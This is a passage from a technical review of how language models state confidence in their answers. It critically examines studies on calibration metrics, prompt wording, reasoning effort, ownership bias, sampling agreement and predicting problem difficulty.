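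The choice of questions also makes models look overconfident. According to Scale Labs, a question could enter the benchmark only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence on every question in a large pool and gets 80% of them right. If the organizers keep only the questions it got wrong, its confidence on those will still be 80%, but its accuracy will be zero. This effect is strongest for the models used to filter the questions. It is weaker for later models but may not disappear, because they probably share some of the same mistakes.

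Phan and colleagues suggested that high calibration error is a sign of hallucination, the confident invention of false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that either can occur without the other. A model that invents every answer and gives each one 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while a model that is always right but states 0% confidence has an error of 100%.

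*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. One human tester got 70.5% right with a Brier score of 0.105, which would have placed within the top three models. A score that low is harder to reach with lower accuracy. Someone with 70.5% accuracy who always stated 70.5% confidence would score about 0.21, twice the tester's score, while a model with 82.7% accuracy would score 0.14 by always stating 82.7%. Evaluators who compare Brier scores between models should therefore also compare accuracy, or compare the terms of the decomposition.

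*ConfidenceBench* includes some unknowable questions, on which a model can only guess. Models tended to rate their answers to these questions at 25%, the floor of the scale, which correctly marked them as guesses but was far below their actual accuracy.

### Three requests to the same models

If stated confidence reflects something stable in the model, different ways of asking for it should give similar results. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Four were instruction-tuned, and the fifth was the base version of the largest. They fixed their hypotheses and pass marks in advance.

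Ghosh and colleagues used six sets of 500 questions. Three tested factual recall, using PopQA questions about well-known subjects, PopQA questions about obscure subjects, and a selection from SimpleQA, a set of short questions written to be difficult for models. The other three tested reasoning, using GSM8K and the easy and hard levels of MATH. For each question, they requested confidence in three ways: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and the bet with a penalty of 2 points.

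Confidence ratings from the three formats hardly agreed. Ghosh and colleagues had set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating two formats as measures of the same thing. The correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and bets, and −0.07 between numbers and bets.

The confidence ratings were also nearly useless on their own, since 13,121 of the 15,000 were 90 or higher. In 26.8% of those cases, the same model passed when Ghosh and colleagues offered it the bet. A model acting on a confidence of 90% would have answered, because the expected gain was 0.7 points for answering and zero for passing.

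The clustering of ratings near 100 explains some of the disagreement. When most ratings are almost the same, the correlation can be near zero even if the two formats don't rank answers in conflicting ways. A yes-or-no bet also cannot correlate perfectly with a graded rating. But neither point explains why the models passed on so many answers they had rated at 90 or more. Some models may have failed to work out what the penalty implied, which would be a failure to reason about the bet and not necessarily a lack of self-knowledge.

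Ghosh and colleagues then compared stated confidence with two other signals: answer agreement, which is how often ten attempts at a question gave the same answer, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a quantity from the model's internal activations. They converted the stated confidence labels to probabilities using a fixed scale. The table covers the 842 test questions that had all three signals. The models answered 28% of these correctly.

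| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Answer agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE and the worst Brier score. Its ratings stayed close to the average accuracy, much like Rater A's, and never rose above 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set that supplied these questions. Answer agreement had twice the ECE but twice the resolution, and the gain in resolution was much larger than the loss in reliability. Answer agreement takes about ten times as much computation because the model must answer each question ten times.

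The low ECE does not show that the models' own ratings were well calibrated, because the figures in the table appear to come from ratings that Ghosh and colleagues had first adjusted to match accuracy, separately for each model and question set. Unadjusted ratings of 90 or more would be at least 60 points too high for answers that are right 28% of the time. The adjustment also adds information about which sets are hard, so some of the remaining resolution may not come from the models' ratings. Ghosh and colleagues noticed a similar effect when they compared stated confidence with the probe. The correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after adjustment, mostly because both signals then reflected differences in difficulty between the sets.

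The adjustment also affected another of their tests. At a cutoff of 50%, they found 90 answers with low stated confidence but high agreement or probe readings, and only 9 with the reverse pattern. The cutoff produced most of this imbalance because the adjusted ratings rarely exceeded 50%, so the imbalance doesn't show that the models were underconfident. Without a cutoff, the average difference between stated confidence and answer agreement was close to zero.

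Ghosh and colleagues had also planned to compare the base model with its instruction-tuned version, but they abandoned the comparison because the base model used almost only the labels "certain" and "no idea". All five models are small by current standards and come from one family, and each set had only 100 test questions per model. Larger models may well respond more consistently.

### Changing the scale

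Ratings also cluster in much larger models. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six of them on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most frequent ratings made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

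Dai and Wang then changed the length of the scale. In every prompt, they defined the bottom as no confidence and the top as absolute certainty, and they converted each rating to a value between 0 and 1 before scoring it. The table shows averages over the three datasets.

| Model | Most frequent rating, 0–100 | AUROC, 0–100 | ECE, 0–100 | ECE, 0–20 | ECE, 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42%) | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
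| Llama-4-Maverick | 90 (36%) | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 90 (39%) | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The AUROC values show that even bunched ratings can separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. A model that gives 100 on most questions and 90 or 80 on the rest may be badly calibrated, but its lower ratings can still be useful warnings of wrong answers, as Rater C's are.

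Dai and Wang recommend the scale from 0 to 20, which gave the lowest ECE for every model. It also did best on their main measure of discrimination, meta-d′, a measure from psychology. They calculated meta-d′ from the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers rated above a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95. It rose from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.22 to 1.34 for Qwen3-30B. These gains are small, and meta-d′ is sensitive to slight shifts in the ratings because the threshold is so close to the most common ones. AUROC needs no threshold and would be a firmer basis for the comparison.

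The accuracies in this study also look suspiciously low. GPT-5.2 got only 78% of the GSM8K problems right, while Han and colleagues measured about 97% for the older o3 on a different part of the dataset. Answer extraction may have missed some correct answers, which would make the models look more overconfident than they were. Missed answers are less likely to explain the differences between scales, because Dai and Wang report that accuracy stayed about the same on all of them.

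The models had more trouble with unusual ranges. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, they did not spread their ratings over the new range. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered only 3% of it. If a model still writes 90 to mean 90%, its rating converts to 0.75. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave ratings well outside the range in 21% of its replies and GPT-5.2 in 9%. All the models still preferred multiples of five, which Dai and Wang suspect comes from how often round numbers appear in the training text.

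The bunching also makes ECE depend heavily on the choice of bins. For Llama-4-Maverick on MMLU, the same answers and ratings gave an ECE of 0.115 with ten bins of equal width and 0.078 with ten bins containing equal numbers of answers. With the 0–20 scale, the two methods differed by less than 0.01. An evaluator who reports ECE should therefore also show how often the model used each rating.

### Changing the wording

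Ratings were more stable when the request kept the same format. Dai and Wang found that asking GPT-5.2 to act as a well-calibrated forecaster had a negligible effect on how well its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. Reversing the labels at the two ends of the scale made the ratings slightly worse at this. The advantage of the 0–20 scale stayed the same under all these wordings and when they raised the temperature from 0 to 0.3 or 1.

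Xia and colleagues tested how two kinds of rewording affected several models' confidence ratings on short factual questions. They first asked each question in ten ways, such as "Answer the question" and "Provide an answer for the question", and kept the request for confidence the same. They compared ratings only between answers with the same meaning, and the ratings for an answer had an average standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. They then varied the request for confidence instead, using five numerical wordings and two lists of labels, and the standard deviation rose to 8.7 points.

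Some of that increase comes from converting labels to numbers. A model's rating drops by 5 points when it answers "Almost Certain" instead of 100%, even if it is equally confident. Larger models gave similar ratings whether the prompt used the word "probability" or "confidence", and whether the scale ended at 1, 10 or 100%. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent, especially when they had to choose a label from a lettered list. This fits the weak agreement that Ghosh and colleagues found in their small models.

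Averages can also hide large swings in confidence. Xia and colleagues give the example of a question about the element with the symbol Ti. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers under all ten wordings, but its confidence was 100% for five of them and 0% for the other five.

Ratings can be stable but uninformative, as they would be if a model always said 95%. In Xia and colleagues' main tests, the AUROC of stated confidence was only 0.60 to 0.66, depending on the dataset. Kadavath and colleagues' method, which uses the probability a model assigns to the reply "True", reached 0.70 to 0.80 on the same datasets. Stated confidence also changed little when a model gave a different answer to the same question, even though at most one of two conflicting answers can normally be right.

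A small change to the request can still matter for a large model. When Han and colleagues tested o3 on GSM8K, it solved nearly all the problems but stated an average confidence of only 84%. When they also asked it to explain its confidence score, its average confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24% to 9%. Its accuracy stayed the same, and it never wrote the explanation. The change had no effect on the calibration errors of o1, o3-mini and o4-mini, but these models had little room to improve because they already stated 99% or 100% confidence on problems they almost always solved.

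## How examples and reasoning change stated confidence

A prompt can raise or lower a model's stated confidence overall, or it can change how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An overall shift can lower the expected calibration error (ECE) but leaves the AUROC unchanged. Several studies of examples and reasoning report only calibration, so any improvement they find may be only an overall shift.

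Most of the ratings below are after-the-fact confidence, which a model states once it has answered. A model states advance confidence before attempting the problem.

### Worked examples with ratings

A worked example can include a confidence rating, as in "How many two-digit numbers are multiples of 7? The answer is 13. Confidence: 95." Such examples might show the model how much ratings should vary, or just give it numbers to copy.

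Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested prompts with three examples, but they measured the model's confidence before it answered. Their prompt gave the question, asked how likely the model was to answer it correctly, and listed ten verbal descriptions from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The results are therefore only indirect evidence about how models rate finished answers.

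They also compared the ratings with a different target. Suppose a model gets the palindrome problem right in 70 of 100 attempts. As an estimate of this success rate, a rating of 70% is perfect. Scored against single answers, the same rating has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. In general, for a rating *s* and a success rate *μ*,

average squared error against single answers = (*s* − *μ*)² + *μ*(1 − *μ*).

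The last term comes from the randomness of the model's answers, and no rating given before the answer can remove it. Yang and colleagues score only the first term. When the rating is given after the answer, the ideal rating depends on that answer. It is 100% if the model answered 8 and 0% if it answered 9, whatever the model's success rate.

Yang and colleagues estimated each success rate from 100 attempts. The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column, calculated from other figures in their paper, shows the approximate score a model would get if its rating were always its average success rate.

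| Dataset | Model | No examples | Three examples | Constant rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Olmo-3-7B | 0.2717 | 0.2802 | 0.1910 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.2459 | 0.2724 | 0.1924 |
| TriviaQA | gpt-oss-20b | 0.1204 | 0.1217 | 0.1579 |
| GSM8K | Olmo-3-7B | 0.0444 | 0.0423 | 0.0410 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 0.0455 | 0.0429 | 0.0413 |
| GSM8K | gpt-oss-20b | 0.0247 | 0.0237 | 0.0268 |

The examples made the ratings slightly worse on TriviaQA and slightly better on GSM8K for all three models. The models solve more than 93% of GSM8K problems, so giving every answer the same high rating scores well there. With examples, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B came closer to the score of a constant rating but did not beat it. The improvement may therefore have come entirely from a change in the overall level of the ratings, and Yang and colleagues do not report how well the ratings separated correct from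 incorrect answers when the prompts included examples.

Of the three models, only gpt-oss-20b did better than a constant rating, and it was the only one that ran as a reasoning model. The prompt told the models to reason about their uncertainty first, and gpt-oss-20b may well have solved the question while doing so. Its ratings would then be closer to confidence stated after answering.

Qwen3-8B's results on SimpleQA show that confidence ratings can be about right on average and still give almost no information about which questions a model can answer. The model answered only 3% of these questions correctly, and its Brier score without examples was 0.467, worse than the 0.311 expected from random numbers. When Yang and colleagues adjusted the ratings using results from training questions, the score fell to 0.027. But the rank correlation between ratings and success rates was 0.02 before the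 adjustment and only 0.04 after it.

None of these scores shows whether models copy the confidence ratings in their examples. A direct test would change only those ratings, say from 95, 90 and 95 to 60, 55 and 60. If the model's ratings on the test problems fell by a similar amount, it would be copying the level of the example ratings. Some copying would not be surprising, because *Calibrate Before Use* found that models favor labels that appear often in their examples.

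### More reasoning before the rating

Reasoning could improve a confidence rating by giving the model something to base it on. A model that has backtracked twice and found two plausible answers has a reason to state low confidence. But a long argument for a wrong answer may make that answer look better supported. *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) cites three studies from 2025 as evidence that models give more accurate ratings when they reason about their own uncertainty.

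In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found a less favorable pattern. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. The drop in ECE is not evidence of better self-assessment, because higher accuracy alone lowers an overconfident model's ECE. On SimpleQA, where extra reasoning hardly raised accuracy, ECE rose.

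They also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, so more reasoning made these models more confident in their wrong answers to these questions. It may have raised their confidence in right answers by more or by less, and without an AUROC we can't tell whether discrimination changed.

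Step-by-step prompts made little difference to the calibration of the study's four reasoning models, which included DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model. The Gemini model's accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) had a correlation of −1 across the five benchmarks. A model that stated the same high confidence on every question, however hard the benchmark, would produce the same correlation.

In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) tested step-by-step prompts on 12 instruction-tuned open-weight models. They gave the models pairs of variables from six published causal graphs and asked whether the first variable directly causes the second. The models answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. For one model, Gemma-4-E4B, a step-by-step prompt lowered the ECE of the ratings on three of the six graphs but did not consistently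 improve AUROC. No prompt style gave the best calibration across all models and graphs.

Across all prompt styles, the average AUROC of stated confidence was 0.36 for the smaller models and 0.45 for the larger ones, so wrong answers tended to receive higher ratings than right ones. Most pairs have no direct link, so most right answers are "no". The models may have been less sure when they answered "no", or they may have taken the number to mean the chance that a link exists. In the second case, "no, 10" would express high confidence but be scored as low confidence.

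Kumar and colleagues also tried five worked examples, alone and together with step-by-step reasoning. The combination produced the highest rate of wrong "yes" answers with a confidence of at least 80. Three of the five examples had the answer "yes", but only 8 of the 42 ordered pairs in the smallest graph are directly linked, and the proportion is lower in larger graphs. The examples may therefore have made "yes" look much more common than it was.

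### A second pass over the reasoning

Mei and colleagues also had a model rate its answers a second time in a new session. The model first answered a question and stated its confidence. The new session then received the reasoning and rated the original answer, but could not replace it. In one example, the model dated an artwork commission to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. On the second pass, the model flagged that its reasoning relied on guesses about the artists' lives and lowered the rating to 20%.

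Of three second-pass prompts tested on GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA, the neutral one, which only told the model to reason about its uncertainty, slightly raised the average ECE. The two critical prompts told the model to look for flaws, and one of them also hid the first rating. Both lowered the average ECE, mostly because of a large improvement on SimpleQA.

The improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. Mei and colleagues suggest the cause may be how Anthropic built Claude, which is not public.

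An instruction to find flaws is likely to lower ratings whether or not the answer is wrong. When a model is overconfident on hard questions, lower ratings alone reduce ECE. On StrategyQA, where the models did better, the critical prompt that hid the first rating slightly raised ECE, which fits this explanation. Mei and colleagues did not measure discrimination, so their results do not show that the second pass lowered confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones.

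Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how well stated confidence separates correct from incorrect answers in gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Asking for confidence with the answer gave an AUROC of 0.73 in mathematics, 0.77 in other sciences and 0.70 in the humanities. A second pass that checked the validity of the reasoning steps gave 0.74, 0.76 and 0.71. When the second pass looked for hedging language instead, the values fell to between 0.68 and 0.72. The models and prompts differ from those of Mei and colleagues, but the two studies suggest that a critical second pass mainly changes the level of the ratings.

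### Answers in the model's own turn

In a chat, a request for after-the-fact confidence usually follows the model's own answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether the answer's position affects the model's stated confidence. They showed six open-weight models the same question and answer, with the answer either in the model's turn or in the user's message, and then asked for a confidence rating. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 70 billion parameters.

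On MMLU, average confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the model's turn, by 18 points for percentages, 27 for verbal labels converted to numbers, and 16 for the probability of replying that the answer was true. The difference varied greatly between models. For percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3-30B and less than 2 for Llama-3.1-70B.

The effect also appeared on GSM8K, where percentages were 10 points higher on average, although Qwen3-30B and Gemma-3-27B showed almost no difference. GPT-5.2, tested only on MMLU, gave percentages 11 points higher for answers in its own turn. If the models had mainly been agreeing with the user, the difference would have gone the other way.

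Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They argue that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been confident in it. On MMLU, however, they placed each of the four options in the model's turn, including the three it would not have chosen, so the effect there comes from the model appearing to have given an answer, whether or not it would have done so. The wording of the percentage request also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", which may account for some of the difference.

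Moving the answer from the model's turn to the user's message improved calibration. For percentages on MMLU, ECE fell by an average of 0.18. Lower ratings would be expected to have this effect, because the ratings were too high. Only one of the four options can be right, so the four ratings for a question should add up to 100%. Depending on the form of request, the average total was between 198% and 315% with the answers in the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% with the answers in the user's message.

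It is less clear whether discrimination also improved. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report no AUROC, and their plots generally show no clear separation between right and wrong answers. However, one group of wrong answers received ratings of up to 60% in the model's turn but near zero when moved to the user's message, so for those answers at least, the move produced a useful warning.

### Ratings for every possible answer

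When a model rates each option separately, its ratings can add up to 200% or 300%. Wang and colleagues instead had models reason about a probability for every candidate answer, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. For open questions, the list ended with "None of the above" to cover any answer the model had not named. They compared this method with simply asking for one answer and one confidence rating. MedQA and MedXpertQA are both sets of medical questions, and MedXpertQA is much harder.

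| Test | Model | AUROC, one rating | AUROC, all candidates | ECE, one rating | ECE, all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.812 | 0.053 | 0.073 |
| MedQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.750 | 0.807 | 0.029 | 0.096 |
| MedQA | Qwen3-4B | 0.663 | 0.672 | 0.224 | 0.044 |
| MedXpertQA | GPT-4.1 | 0.551 | 0.656 | 0.564 | 0.290 |
| MedXpertQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.548 | 0.574 | 0.573 | 0.275 |
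| MedXpertQA | Qwen3-4B | 0.548 | 0.564 | 0.808 | 0.472 |

Rating all the candidates changed both the level of stated confidence and how well it separated correct from incorrect answers. ECE fell sharply on MedXpertQA, where the models were very overconfident. It rose for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 on MedQA, probably because these models get about 90% of the questions right and the new ratings were too low. AUROC rose in every row, but the gain was substantial only for GPT-4.1 and, on MedQA, for DeepSeek-V3. The best AUROC on MedXpertQA was 0.656, which is too low for the ratings to filter answers reliably.

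The AUROC formula printed in the paper gives no credit for ties, which would favor any method that spreads the ratings out. The software probably counted ties in the usual way, because ratings bunched near the top still scored about 0.55.

Models wrote the most text when they had to rate every candidate, so the gain might have come from longer reasoning in general. To test this, Wang and colleagues tried a longer prompt with detailed instructions on how to assess confidence. They conclude that the gain came from the distribution, not the more complex instructions. This helps explain why more reasoning effort did so little for the models that Mei and colleagues tested, since a model can reason at length in support of one answer without assessing how likely the others are.

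### Training that changes the ratings

Training can shift ratings further than most prompts can. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each of their models with its base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Instruction tuning made stated confidence less well calibrated. For example, the ECE of Llama-3.1-70B's percentages rose from 0.17 in the base version to 0.41 in the tuned version with its chat format. The same was true of the probabilities that models assign directly to the options. Tuning raised the average ECE by 0.13, and the chat format added another 0.03.

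Training can also target the ratings directly. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewards a model for right answers and for ratings that match the outcomes. The table shows the results for a single stated rating. The untrained model is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which also appears to be the model they started training from. HotpotQA has general-knowledge questions that require combining several facts, and MedCaseReasoning has clinical diagnosis cases.

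| Training data | Test | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | HotpotQA | 0.642 | 0.647 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.838 | 0.054 |
| None | MedCaseReasoning | 0.647 | 0.612 |
| HotpotQA | MedCaseReasoning | 0.646 | 0.454 |
| MedCaseReasoning | MedCaseReasoning | 0.619 | 0.355 |

Training on HotpotQA greatly improved both ECE and AUROC on new HotpotQA questions. On the medical cases, it lowered ECE but did not change AUROC, so the model still gave lower ratings there but was no better at telling which diagnoses were wrong. Training on the medical cases did not improve discrimination there either. Ratings for all candidates showed much the same pattern. This may be because the model learned to recognize which kinds of HotpotQA question it tends to get right, and the medical cases offer fewer such cues.

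### Stated confidence with answer agreement

Repeated attempts provide information that a single reply doesn't contain. Del and colleagues combined stated confidence with answer agreement, the share of attempts that gave the most frequent answer:

combined score = ½ × agreement + ½ × average confidence of the attempts that gave that answer.

Suppose a model tries the palindrome problem twice and answers 8 both times, with confidence ratings of 90% and 80%. The combined score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.85 = 0.925. If it instead answers 8 with 90% confidence and then 9 with 80%, the software picks one answer at random. If the software picks 8, the score is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.70. Disagreement lowers the score substantially even when both ratings are high.

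Del and colleagues tested this on 17 tasks with up to eight attempts per question. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models and the tasks in each field.

| Signal | Attempts | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
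| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement and stated confidence from two attempts worked better than using either signal alone from eight. With two attempts, the answers either match or differ, so agreement can only sort questions into two groups. Stated confidence can rank the questions within each group. The two signals were also only weakly correlated when there were few attempts, so each added information. The choice of weights hardly mattered as long as both signals were given some weight.

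Del and colleagues conclude that combining the signals helps most in mathematics, where the gain from one attempt to two was 13 points. Much of this comes from the 23-point gain on AIME, which has only 60 problems. The average gain on the other two mathematics tasks was about 8 points, close to the 6 points in the other fields.

These results concern only discrimination. An evaluator has to adjust the combined score using questions with known answers before treating it as a probability of being right. Comparing repeated attempts also cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If it always counts all nine first digits as valid, every attempt will give 9.

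Kumar and colleagues found that agreement also did better than stated confidence on causal questions. For the larger models, agreement across the five prompt styles had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.45 for stated confidence. They report that the differences between their methods were not statistically significant, but with only six datasets, their test could not have found a significant difference. The lowest *p*-value it can produce is 2 ÷ 2⁶, or about 0.031, and correcting for six comparisons between methods raises this to 0.1875. That is the lowest value they report.

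### Whether the request changes accuracy

Asking a model for its confidence could lead to more careful reasoning or distract from the problem. There is little evidence either way. Wang and colleagues report accuracy with and without a request for a single confidence rating, although their study was not designed to compare the two. Across four models and five datasets, accuracy with the request was higher in ten cases, lower in nine and the same in one. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 3.9, with an average gain of 0.3.

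Qwen3-4B lost accuracy on four of the five datasets, while DeepSeek-V3 gained a little on all five. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance. Rating every candidate answer may slightly reduce accuracy. On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 79.7% to 78.6% for Qwen3-30B. With so many questions, chance alone is unlikely to explain both losses.

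If an evaluator requests the confidence rating in a separate message after the model has answered, the request cannot affect the answer. However, the answer will then be in the model's own turn, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models give higher ratings to answers that appear there. Copying the question and answer into a user message in a new conversation avoids both effects.

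## Ratings of difficulty and predictions of success

A prompt can also ask a model how hard a problem is, how much effort it takes, or whether the model would solve it. The right reply may depend on how hard the problem is for people, how hard it is for a group of models, or how likely this particular model is to solve it. Examiners measure difficulty for people by the share of test-takers who get a problem wrong. Population difficulty is the same share for a reference group of models. To estimate one model's chance of success, an evaluator needs that model's own attempts. A rating can be accurate for one of these measures and nearly useless for another, and some studies have asked about one and scored the replies against another.

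### One problem, three difficulties

One problem in HARP, a benchmark of competition mathematics, concerns a complex number *z* that satisfies

12|*z*|² = 2|*z* + 2|² + |*z*² + 1|² + 31.

The task is to find *z* + 6/*z*. If *a* is the real part of *z*, the equation rearranges to (|*z*|² − 6)² + 4(*a* + 1)² = 0. Both squares must be zero, so |*z*|² = 6 and *a* = −1. Because |*z*|² = 6, 6/*z* is the complex conjugate of *z*, and the sum is 2*a*, or −2.

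In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on this problem, and only Qwen3-8B and one other solved it. The researchers then gave Qwen3-8B seven reworded versions with the same mathematics, including a dialogue and a Chinese translation. It got two right and three wrong, and the software found no answer for the other two. The problem is therefore hard for this group of models, and Qwen3-8B's first answer made it look more reliable than it was. Neither result measures how hard the problem is for people, which probably depends on how easily they spot the two squares.

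The reverse happened with another HARP problem, which gives √(*x* + 2) = 2 and asks for (*x* + 2)². The answer is 4² = 16. Only one of the eight models, Qwen3-8B, failed the problem, and it then answered all seven rewordings correctly.

### Difficulty for other models

Bao and colleagues define the population difficulty of a problem *p* for a group *M* of models as

*D*(*p*) = (number of models in *M* that get *p* wrong) ÷ (number of models in *M*).

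To test how well one model's ratings predict population difficulty, they left that model out of the group so that its own failures could not affect the target. The eight models have 8 to 70 billion parameters and belong to, or derive from, seven developers' model families. The problems were 500 from HARP and 500 from E2H-AMC, a set drawn from the American Mathematics Competitions. Both sets have human-based difficulty labels. The rank correlation between these labels and population difficulty was 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC, so difficulty for models only partly matches difficulty for people.

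The model was asked for three kinds of rating before it attempted the problem. The prompt for self-rated difficulty began "Rate how hard the following problem is for a strong AI model" and gave a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5 ("competition / olympiad level"). This scale is awkward for competition problems because a 5 could be justified for every one of them. The second prompt included the instruction "Estimate the probability that you would answer the problem below correctly" and required a whole number from 0 to 100. For the third rating, the model had to indicate how certain it was that it would answer correctly, using five labels from "very sure" to "very unsure".

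The table shows how well these ratings and some signals from the model's behavior predicted population difficulty. The figures are average rank correlations, with the sign of each signal chosen so that a positive value is the expected result.

| Signal | HARP | E2H-AMC | Models (HARP / E2H-AMC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of answer under rewording | 0.532 | 0.557 | 4 / 4 |
| Spread of answers over repeated attempts | 0.509 | 0.508 | 4 / 4 |
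| Length of the solution | 0.573 | 0.489 | 8 / 8 |
| Self-rated difficulty | 0.466 | 0.390 | 5 / 4 |
| Uncertainty stated as a number | 0.386 | 0.293 | 5 / 4 |
| Uncertainty stated as a label | 0.291 | 0.338 | 5 / 4 |
| Average uncertainty about the next token | 0.236 | 0.262 | 8 / 8 |

Self-rated difficulty did better than the stated probability on both sets, but the two prompts asked about different things. The difficulty prompt asked about "a strong AI model", which is close to the target, while the probability prompt asked about "you". A model that knew exactly which problems it would solve would still lose points on the probability prompt wherever its results differed from those of the other models. The comparison therefore does not show that models know more about problems than about themselves. A fair test would score the probabilities against the model's own results.

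The rows also cover different models, so we can conclude little from small gaps between them. On HARP, the correlation for rewording ranged from 0.474 to 0.585 across four models, a wider spread than the gap between the averages for rewording and self-rated difficulty. Rewording also takes much more computation. It requires seven rewritten problems and seven full solutions, whereas a difficulty rating requires one digit, and solution length requires nothing extra once the model has written the solution.

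The rewording score is the share of the 21 pairs of answers that disagree. For the complex-number problem, the two right answers form one matching pair and the three identical wrong answers form three, so the other 17 pairs disagree and the score is 17/21, or 0.81. Missing answers always count as disagreement, so some of the apparent uncertainty may come from failures to extract an answer.

Population difficulty is a noisy target when it is estimated from only eight models. Bao and colleagues divided their models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and compared the difficulties computed from each group. The median rank correlation was 0.82 on E2H-AMC but only 0.46 on HARP. The formula psychologists use to estimate a longer test's reliability from its halves implies that even a perfect signal could reach a correlation with population difficulty of only about 0.78 on HARP, against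 0.94 on E2H-AMC. The self-ratings on HARP are therefore closer to the best possible result than their correlation of 0.466 suggests. HARP's multiple-choice format probably adds to the noise, because a model that cannot solve a problem still has a one-in-five chance of guessing the answer.

Even when a model solved a problem, other models were more likely to fail it if the first model's answer changed with the wording, with correlations of 0.42 on HARP and 0.55 on E2H-AMC. Among problems that the model got wrong, the correlation was much weaker, at 0.18 for the two sets together. Outside mathematics, the correlations were between 0.24 and 0.48 on reading comprehension, logic and academic knowledge. But those tests used only three models, which appears to leave just two in the reference group, so a problem's difficulty could only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

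### Difficulty for students

Models are poor at predicting which questions students will find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared ratings from 21 models with students' results on four sets of exam questions: the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The prompt included the correct answer to each question. The rank correlation averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on the medical questions to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. More capable models were not reliably better; for example, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44 across the four sets and the newer GPT-5 averaged 0.34.

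Li and colleagues also had the models answer the questions, and used the results to estimate how hard each question was for the models as a group. These estimates correlated with difficulty for students at 0.13 on the medical questions and 0.39 on SAT mathematics, almost the same as the average model's ratings. Many questions that are hard for students are easy for models. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models.

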